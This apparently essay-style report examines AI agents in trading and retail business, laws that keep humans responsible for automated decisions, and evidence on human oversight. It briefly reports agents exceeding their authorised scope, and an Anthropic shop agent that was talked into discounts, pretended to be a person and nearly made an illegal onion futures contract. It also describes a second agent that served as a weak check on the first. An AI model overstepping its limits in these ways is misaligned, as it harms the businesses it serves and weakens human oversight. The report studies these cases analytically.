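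An agent also chooses among many kinds of action. It might search the web, write a program, email a supplier or agree to a contract. If it takes 20 steps and has five options at each, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences, and the same request may lead to different sequences on different runs. A firm can test a trading program on extreme prices and unusually heavy trading, but it can't list every sentence an agent might read or every response it might give.

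### Research at Man Group

Man Group, which manages more than $225 billion, has an agent system called AlphaGPT that invents trading strategies. Nearly all the public information about it comes from the firm's own staff. According to Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, one agent proposes an idea, a second writes the code and a third evaluates the results.

The first agent reads academic papers and descriptions of datasets, then proposes an idea and an economic reason for it. For example, it might suggest buying shares in retailers where card payments are growing, because investors may not yet have noticed the extra sales. The other agents turn the idea into a rule and calculate how that rule would have performed on past data.

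In AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, the portfolio manager Ziang Fang says that neither people nor agents may reverse an idea after seeing the results. Otherwise, an agent could turn a losing rule into a profitable one by selling whenever the original rule bought.

This matters more when agents can test thousands of ideas. If a rule passes when its average return is more than two standard errors above zero, about 230 of 10,000 worthless rules will pass by chance, or about 460 if the agent can also reverse the rules that did badly. Republic World cites Harvey, Liu and Zhu, who argued in 2016 for requiring three standard errors, which would cut the 230 to 13 or 14.

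People then decide whether to use the strategy. Developers read the code line by line, which should catch what Man calls drift, where the AI describes one idea and programs a slightly different one. An investment committee holds the strategy to the same thresholds as ideas from human researchers. After a strategy goes live, the firm compares its results with those from the tests.

In July 2026 Man's technology chief, Gary Collier, said that 15 or 20 models had passed this process and that the committee had judged them fit to trade clients' assets (*One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*, The Transcript Desk). An earlier Hedgeweek report, *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*, mentioned several dozen approved signals. The two figures may refer to different things, since one model can combine several signals. Neither shows how much money the strategies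 manage or whether they have made a profit.

AlphaGPT therefore works at level 2, recommendation. Once the committee approves a strategy, its code can trade within limits (level 4), like the code of any other systematic fund. By then the agent has produced a fixed rule that people can read and test, so the firm does not have to predict what the agent will do next. WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* also quotes Collier as saying that human committees still vet the agents' ideas. In Republic World's account of the industry, people also make the separate decisions about capital and position sizes.

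Collier said Man is careful because it has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' interests and never wants its only explanation for a trade to be that the AI did it. Man has time to wait for a committee because it typically holds investments for days, weeks or months. The written reasons help the committee only up to a point, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a pattern that is a coincidence.

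Firms report that agents save a lot of time on research. Man's finance chief, Antoine Forterre, said that agents had cut the time for one type of company analysis by 80%, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026). Another hedge fund firm, Balyasny, says that about 95% of its investment teams use its AI research platform, and that one agent cut the time for an economic analysis from two days to about 30 minutes. Republic World took the Balyasny figures from a case study by OpenAI, which sells AI models, so both companies had a reason to present good results. Analysts still have to decide what to buy after they get the research.

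### Why professionals hold back

*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that many traders doubt agents will replace them soon, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but their concern about rogue agents has some basis. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents had exceeded their authorised scope.

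Financial firms have given similar reasons to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee had found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core trading and investment or for decisions on loans and insurance. One of the main reasons was that firms found the systems too hard to interpret and predict, and thought the risks of using them for important decisions outweighed the gains.

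The committee expected the risks to the financial system to grow, and said adoption might speed up considerably as the technology improved. In the regulators' survey that October, however, few firms planned to let agents execute trades within a year.

### Agents in retail accounts

Individual investors can already delegate more than most of these firms do. Robinhood, Webull and other brokers let customers connect agents such as Claude or Codex, which can then buy and sell without the customer approving each trade. The broker Moomoo began allowing this in April 2026. Its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimated that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times.

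This forecast comes from someone selling the service. Frequent traders contribute the most to trading volume, so far fewer than a fifth of customers might be using agents.

At Robinhood, agents trade in a separate account and the customer receives a notification of every trade. The customer limits the agent by choosing how much money to put in that account, so this is level 4 control. If she puts in $3,000 of her $50,000 savings, the agent can't trade the other $47,000. The notifications let her monitor the trades, but if she reads them in the evening, the trades have already gone through.

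Some customers report excellent results. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, said his account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, partly through one options trade that returned more than 500%. His gain is weak evidence that his agent is skilful, because some of the many people who make such risky bets will do as well by luck.

The article also describes a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which researchers asked AI models for a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios of highly valued companies that often appeared in the media, and these portfolios did not seem to do better than passive benchmarks. The paper is more useful than customers' own reports, though devising a general strategy is a different task from following a customer's detailed rules.

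Accountability is probably part of the reason individuals delegate when institutions don't. A person who loses her own money doesn't have to explain the loss to a client or regulator, whereas Man's committee might have to explain a bad trade to both. Institutions also have much more money at stake. A mistake that wipes out a $3,000 account might spoil someone's holiday, but the same percentage loss at a pension fund could reduce thousands of people's retirement income.

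Individuals also have a worse alternative to an agent than funds do. A fund compares an agent with its analysts and with software it has tested for years, while an individual compares it with her own decisions, which she may make in her spare time. India's market regulator found that about 91% of individual traders in equity derivatives lost money in the financial year 2024–25, according to Republic World. An agent could trade quite badly and still improve on those results. One options trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that his agent was like a version of himself without emotions.

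A simpler explanation is that a broker can get a lot of agent trading from its few keenest customers, each of whom can decide alone. An investment firm has to persuade its risk department, its compliance staff and a committee, any of which can refuse. The brokers' customers could therefore be just as wary of algorithms, on average, as the managers in earlier experiments. Brokers that earn more when customers trade more also have a reason to offer agents, whether or not the agents make money for the customers.

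### Anthropic's office shop

Running a business is a broader test than trading. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. For about a month in 2025, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 decided what to stock, set prices and answered customers, most of whom were Anthropic staff. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the fridge and played the part of wholesalers.

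The shop lost money, and its largest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than the agent had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only noted the request. Staff talked it into discounts and free goods. After one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also spent part of two days writing as if it were a person, and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know exactly what triggered this behavior.

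Phase two went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). The company used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Few weeks now ended in a loss.

Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most effective changes. But it made many changes over the same period, and its staff grew tired of asking for discounts, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from better models. The agent also had a good deal of human help. It had no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase, and staff stepped in when customers took advantage of it.

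Anthropic also tried putting a second agent in charge of the shopkeeper. This "chief executive" set sales targets, and the shopkeeper needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. The two agents used the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so the chief executive was a poor check on the shopkeeper.

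The agents also nearly made an illegal contract. An employee proposed fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, and the agents suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the price rose to $0.80, the shop would pay the employee the difference, $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The contract was worth only $260, so a spending limit set high enough for normal trading would have let it through. To stop such mistakes, a firm would have to restrict the kinds of contract an agent can make as well as their size.

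These conditions were harder than most shops face, because many customers were trying to trick the agent. Anthropic later invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to try to trick it too, and they found ways to get free goods. But a public shop would also attract people looking for free goods, who might do more damage than colleagues having fun. By April 2026 Anthropic had reported a further experiment, a marketplace, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026).

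### Trading contests

Testing a language model on old prices can be misleading because its training data may include what happened next. A model trained in 2026, for example, was probably trained on accounts of how the market crash of March 2020 ended. Live contests avoid this problem because the model trades on prices set after its training.

The start-up Nof1 gave several models $10,000 each to trade without human approval in a series called Alpha Arena. The figures below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) and Republic World's article relaying a Bloomberg report from May 2026.

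| | Season 1 | Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | 3 November 2025 | Early December 2025 |
| What the models traded | Cryptocurrencies | US technology shares |
| Length | Just over two weeks | Two weeks |
| Entrants | Six models | Eight models in four competitions |
| Profitable results | 2 of 6 | 6 of 32 |
| Best model | Qwen3 Max, up 22% | Grok 4.20, up 12% on average |
| Combined result | Down about 30% | Down about a third |

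GPT-5 finished last in the first season, with $4,126. In the second, its successor GPT-5.1 came second, while Qwen3 Max, which had won the first season, did not reach the top three. The markets differed and some models were new, but rankings that change this much within weeks are a poor guide to skill.

Grok 4.20's results look more impressive, because it made money in all four competitions while the other seven models made a profit in only two of their 28 attempts. If every attempt had a 19% chance of a profit (six in 32) and the competitions were independent, the chance that any of the eight models would make a profit in all four was only about 1%. But ForkLog's account suggests that the competitions covered the same two weeks, so one lucky bet on technology shares could have paid off in all four.

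A gain of 12% in two weeks could also be luck. Suppose a model has no skill and borrows money to make large bets, so that its portfolio has a volatility of 60% a year, or about 12% over two weeks. It will gain at least 12% in a two-week period about one time in six. If eight such models make independent bets, there is a 75% chance that at least one will gain that much.

The losses are somewhat better evidence, because they recur across contests. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests, and the median model made a profit in only two. But the contests were short, and AI companies have since released more capable models. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that language models need sophisticated supporting software and data to have a chance of making money. A firm that built such software might do better, so the contests are mainly evidence against giving a general model money and a short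 set of instructions.

They also show how much the models' behaviour can differ. With identical instructions, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If each trade was for $2,000 and cost 0.1%, trading costs would be about $316 for Grok and $2,836 for Qwen, more than a quarter of Qwen's starting money. A firm that replaced one model with another could therefore change its trading substantially even if it kept the same instructions.

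### Many agents, one model

If thousands of investors use agents with the same model, the agents may all sell at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold £100,000 of a company's shares, and ambiguous news gives each a 10% chance of selling. If they decide independently, about 100 will sell, for a total of £10 million and rarely more than £13 million. If they share a model and always interpret the news in the same way, there is a 90% chance that none will sell and a 10% chance that all will, putting £100 million of shares on the market at once. Average sales are £10 million in both cases. An investor can't tell the two cases apart from her own agent's record, and a limit on each agent's holdings wouldn't prevent the agents from selling together.

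Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes, since their owners give them different instructions and data, but there is little evidence on where. Alpha Arena found large differences between models, but it didn't test whether many copies of one model would agree. The working paper on AI investment advice is more worrying, because the models it tested favoured similar companies.

Funds have crowded into the same trades without language models. In 2007 several quantitative funds rushed to sell at the same time and lost heavily. Texas McCombs' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* gives an example from the summer of 2025, when funds that bet on some shares and against others lost an estimated 4% in under two months while markets rose 8%. It argues that dozens of funds using the same two or three models and the same news would take the same positions. That is plausible, but firms like Man add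 their own data and put strategies through their own committees, which should make the strategies less alike.

The Financial Policy Committee is concerned that firms have too little reason to prevent this. A firm choosing a model considers its own costs and profits, but everyone would share the damage from a sudden market fall. The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to study agents in payments and financial markets. In a letter published in April 2026, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank was working with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect trading. The Bank's tests will focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

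Surveys of regulated firms could miss many of the agents. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a river scientist who had never traded before describes building a system that trades day and night without supervision on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The article reports that AI agents operate more than 30% of the accounts on Polymarket, one such market. It also predicts that machines will dominate most heavily traded markets within three years, but gives little evidence for such fast growth.

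The scientist suggests that exchanges should pause trading when too many orders come from agents with the same model. An ordinary trading halt responds only after prices have moved, so this kind of pause could start sooner. But an order to sell 1,000 shares looks the same whichever model produced it. The exchange would need brokers or AI companies to tell it which model each agent used, and a customer who ran a model on her own computer could easily withhold that information.

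## Laws that keep a person responsible for automated decisions

A broker's customer may let an agent trade without approving each order, and the law gives firms similar freedom over most decisions about inventory, prices and investments. A shop, for example, may let software place every order for oat milk. A trading firm has to authorise, test and limit its algorithms, but its staff don't have to approve individual orders. So the law doesn't explain why Zara's managers rejected so many markdowns, or why merchants at the car-parts retailer kept products that the software recommended dropping.

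Some laws affect automated business decisions without requiring a person to approve them. It is illegal for competitors to agree to fix prices, whether staff or software set them. British company directors must exercise independent judgment, so a board probably couldn't buy a rival just because a model had picked it. The laws that do require a person's involvement mostly concern decisions about people, such as refusing someone a loan or dismissing a worker.

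| Law | Decisions covered | What a person must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects on someone | Make the decision, unless an exception applies | Since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Much the same | Step in if the person affected asks | Since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
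| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through apps | Make any decision to suspend or dismiss | Once each country passes its own law |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the software's output if it is the main basis | From July 2027 |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone credit or a job would normally qualify, but choosing which advert to show them usually wouldn't.

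A firm may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person has some role in it. In guidance they endorsed in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority took the same position in draft guidance in 2025, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). Suppose a lender's software sends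 out refusals at six every evening unless an employee has changed them. This is nominally level 3 control, a default that a person can override, but the refusals are still solely automated if nobody looks at them.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after seeing a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data the applicant considered wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions.

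The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects.

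In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority as well as formal authority. That makes it harder for a firm to avoid the rule by giving an employee the right to disagree with a score. But real authority is hard to prove, because a lender whose staff check every application and nearly always agree with the score could have the same refusal rate as one whose staff never look. A regulator would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how long staff spent on each case and what information they used.

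Uber's case was simpler because regulators found no human involvement at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) confirms that the decisions were automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

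The regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has ended the practices but appealed against the fine, so a court may still reject the findings. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says its policies include human reviews, and that the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR.

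In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. For example, an online lender that receives 300 applications a day could hire people to assess them, so it may struggle to show that automation is necessary under the present wording. Under the proposal, the option of hiring people would no longer count against the lender, though applicants could still ask for a person to intervene.

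The proposal is part of a wider package to simplify EU data rules. Member state governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides agree on a text, the original Article 22 applies.

### Britain's looser rule

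Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Firms that have a lawful reason for using people's data may make such decisions about them without getting their consent or showing that a contract makes automation necessary. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

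In exchange, a firm must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment, have a person intervene if they ask, and let them contest the result. A British employer may therefore reject job applicants by software and review only the cases of those who object. An employer in the EU could do this only if the decision fell under one of the three exceptions.

Review on request is cheaper, but it depends on people knowing that something went wrong. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are mistakes. If one in five of those 100 people asks for a review, an employee looks at 20 of the mistakes and the other 80 stand. The EU's rule leaves a similar gap when a firm uses the exceptions for contracts or consent, because they also require human intervention only on request.

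### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, companies that develop high-risk AI systems must make it possible for people to oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
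- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The firm using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act doesn't generally require them to approve each output, so a system that acts within limits while someone monitors it (level 4) could comply. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces on camera. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have confirmed it.

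High-risk uses include recruitment, promotion and dismissal, credit scoring (except for software that detects financial fraud), exam marking, access to public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. It does not list ordering inventory, pricing retail goods or trading shares.

The boundary can be hard to apply, as in the case of the warehouse that times its pickers. The Act treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, but it excludes software that only follows rules people have written. A program that divides items by hours and warns anyone below 85% might therefore not count as AI. If the warehouse replaced that program with a model trained on past shifts to predict which workers were likely to fall behind, Article 14 would apply, even if the model made fewer mistakes.

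Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 therefore doesn't yet bind any firm, but a company buying hiring software for the next five years has reason to plan for it.

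### Workers who take jobs through apps

The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter and covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close their accounts, and unlike Article 22, the directive has no exception for consent or contracts. Platforms must also explain important decisions and reply within two weeks when a worker asks for a review.

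The directive tries to give reviewers some independence. Reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

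Requiring a person to decide every suspension can delay urgent ones. If a thief takes over a driver's account on a Saturday night, software could lock it within a second, but a person might take an hour to reach the case. A platform could reduce the delay by having staff on duty all night, but it couldn't let the software lock the account and have someone review the decision on Monday.

Another part of the directive may discourage platforms from using software to direct workers at all. The law presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), those facts include automated monitoring and decision-making. A platform whose app sets routes, times deliveries and penalises refusals therefore gives its couriers evidence that they are employees with a right to holiday pay.

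Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the EU's deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). 444 reports that about ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already adopted parts of the directive.

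Germany was among the countries that missed the deadline. Its labour ministry said that ministries were still negotiating and that it would publish a draft bill soon, according to dpa-AFX's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026). Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the government doesn't currently plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. A German warehouse picker would therefore gain nothing from the directive, even if software managed her much as it manages a courier.

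The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. In the meantime, if a platform automatically closes a German courier's account, the courier can still use Article 22, with its exceptions. The Commission can take late governments to court. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

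### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California's governor vetoed a bill on automated discipline and dismissal in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). The governor signed a new one on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its sponsor called it the first of its kind in the United States.

The law in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) prohibits an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. That person may use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work, or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

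The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

The law's definition of automated systems includes data analytics that produce a score, so it probably covers the warehouse's picker ratings even if the EU's AI Act doesn't. But its corroboration rule might not protect the pickers. Suppose the software again rates every picker at 83% because its standard rate is out of date. A supervisor who checks one worker's scanner records will find that the worker did pick at the recorded speed. She may then confirm the warning, because the data are accurate and the mistake is in the standard. If she asks why all 15 pickers failed at once, she should conclude that the rating is misleading, and the employer could not use it. But the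 law doesn't require her to look beyond the scanner records.

Employers face a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If the warehouse warned all 15 pickers without any check, and each warning counted as one violation, the penalty would be $7,500. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. If they sue, they can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could cost an employer much more. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps workers who complain to the commissioner, because workers rarely have access to a firm's records.

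The law doesn't cover hiring, pay or scheduling. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides other protection against algorithmic management. It's unclear whether the law covers drivers for apps. It protects employees, and California treats most of these drivers as contractors, but the law defines employing someone to include engaging them to work.

### A named person in British finance

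Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes a named person responsible for each important area of a financial firm, though British financial regulation generally doesn't require that a human make any given decision. The regulator must approve that person before they take the job, and a written statement sets out what they are responsible for. When the firm breaks a rule in their area, the regulator can fine or ban them if it can show that they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

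Suppose a bank lets software approve loans of up to £10,000, and the software starts lending to people who can't afford to repay. The regulator would ask whether the senior manager for lending had made sure that the bank tested the software, set sensible limits and acted on early complaints. It wouldn't expect her to have read every application. She can delegate all the individual decisions but remains responsible for how the bank makes them.

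Regulators have used these powers when technology failed. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that the former officer had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly managed the supplier responsible for the move.

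Laws that hold managers personally responsible don't forbid automation, but they may make managers more cautious about it than their firms would like. Suppose automated lending would earn a bank £5 million a year, with a 2% annual chance of a failure costing £50 million. The bank would gain £4 million a year on average. The senior manager's annual bonus might rise by £20,000, but if a failure would cost her £2 million in future earnings, her expected loss is £40,000 a year. She will refuse unless the bank pays her more or she can make a failure less likely.

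Firms nevertheless seem to accept the regime. In the Mills Review (Mills 2026, *AI and the future of retail financial services*), no firm argued for changing this model of accountability, but firms wanted clearer guidance on how to comply as they automate more. This is some evidence that personal responsibility isn't the main obstacle to automation in British finance, although firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator that they want less of it.

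Mills, an executive director at the FCA, agreed that the regime still applies. He expects people's work to shift from carrying out tasks to setting permissions and watching results, and thinks full autonomy is unlikely to be compatible with current regulation or acceptable to the British public. In the review's consumer survey, 20% of people said they would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set. The review recommends that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous systems and adapt its rules, but doesn't propose that a person approve each decision. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the report and defended the regulator's reliance on broad principles, including the Senior Managers Regime.

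The review also warns that responsibility becomes harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on outside suppliers. A lender might buy a credit model from one company, which built it on a second company's language model. If an update to the language model makes the credit model refuse good applicants, the lender's senior manager has to answer to the regulator for a change she didn't make and may not have known about. Respondents to the Cambridge survey of financial firms, AI vendors and regulators were split over who should answer for AI failures. The British regime holds the lender and its managers responsible to the regulator, but it doesn't decide how the lender and its suppliers should share the cost.

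### Protection or a nominal approver

Supporters of these laws argue that firms have too little reason to check decisions when mistakes harm someone else. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that in the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and may not represent platform workers in general. But even a much lower rate of mistakes would be serious for people who lose their income while they wait for someone to review their case.

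Suppose a platform suspends 2,000 workers a month, and 200 of the suspensions are mistakes that cost each worker €500. A ten-minute review of every case at €30 an hour would cost the platform €10,000 a month. If it caught half the mistakes, it would save workers €50,000. The platform may still refuse to pay for it, because workers get most of the benefit and other workers can take the suspended workers' jobs. A legal duty to review suspensions can therefore be worthwhile even if no platform would review them by choice.

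Critics can use the same example, in which a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each case costs the platform only about €333 a month. She may approve almost everything because she has no time to look for mistakes. The platform can then say that a person made every decision, even though workers are no better off. If a wrongful suspension becomes a scandal, she may also take the blame for the software's decision, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

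A nominal approver could leave people with fewer rights under Article 22, because the right to contest a decision applies only if the decision is solely automated. If a platform persuades a court that its reviewer's 20 seconds count as real involvement, it escapes both the ban and the duty to let workers contest the result. The SCHUFA ruling and the guidance on token gestures make this defence harder but don't rule it out.

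The newer laws partly close this gap. The Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to an explanation and a review of important decisions that software only supported. California's law applies whenever software is the primary basis for a decision, and requires the employer to prove that it complied. These provisions answer the critics better than just requiring a human to make the decision, because a worker can still challenge a decision after someone has approved it.

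They will also cost firms more, and both sides have an interest in how strictly governments apply them. A California Senate committee, analyzing an earlier version of SB 947, acknowledged that automated systems can make employers more efficient but also noted concerns about transparency and fairness. In a campaign guide, Europe's trade union confederation accuses platforms of lobbying to weaken or delay the directive (ETUC, 2026).

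A regulator can easily show that nobody reviewed a decision if the firm has no record of a review, but it's harder to show that a reviewer barely examined it. The regulator could ask how long the reviewer spent on each case, what evidence she opened and how often she overruled the software. It could also add cases with known mistakes and see whether she catches them. A firm that expects such a test has a reason to give her ten minutes on each case instead of 20 seconds.

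## Whether human oversight improves automated decisions

A reviewer who has ten minutes for each case may still miss the software's mistakes or change decisions that were right. In experiments, people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. Human review remains popular despite this. Bowie (2026) reports in *AI assistants for human overseers?* that speakers at a recent Bloomberg event stressed the importance of keeping a human in the loop.

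### What a reviewer needs to catch a mistake

Suppose a lender's software refuses a creditworthy full-time nurse because someone typed her annual income as £3,200 instead of £32,000. To catch the mistake, a reviewer needs time, information, skill, the power to act and a reason to care. In 20 seconds, the reviewer can read the score but not the application. Even with ten minutes, she will miss the mistake if her screen shows the typed figure and not the payslip. She needs enough skill to notice that £3,200 is implausible for a full-time nurse. She can't help the applicant if her manager forbids changes to the software's decisions, as some managers at Poland's employment service did. And if her bonus depends on how many cases she closes, she loses money by taking the time to open the payslip.

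She needs all five, so small weaknesses add up. If each is present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, she can catch at most 59% of the mistakes.

Even a well-equipped reviewer may defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias. Green (2021) describes two forms of it in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. For example, an insurance investigator might pay a suspicious claim because the software hadn't flagged it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check. In London, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

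Reviewers also sometimes trust software too little. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised the number of people in detention. Telling reviewers to trust software less may therefore replace one kind of mistake with another. They need to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and Green concludes from the research that people are usually poor at this. However, one evaluation found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

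### People, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

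A firm that must have a person decide should compare a person using AI with a person working alone, and by that standard AI helps. But a firm that is free to automate should compare the person using AI with whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI.

When people chose between fixed options, the combination of person and algorithm did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better, but only 34 of the results came from such tasks, so that gain could be due to chance. Approving a loan or a stock order is much more like choosing between options than creating something.

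A person and an AI together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and people with the AI's help were 69% accurate. At identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

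If so, oversight works worst where firms are most likely to want automation. Green makes a similar point using Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". An organisation adopts software because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check the software. Their skills may also decline once they stop doing the work themselves.

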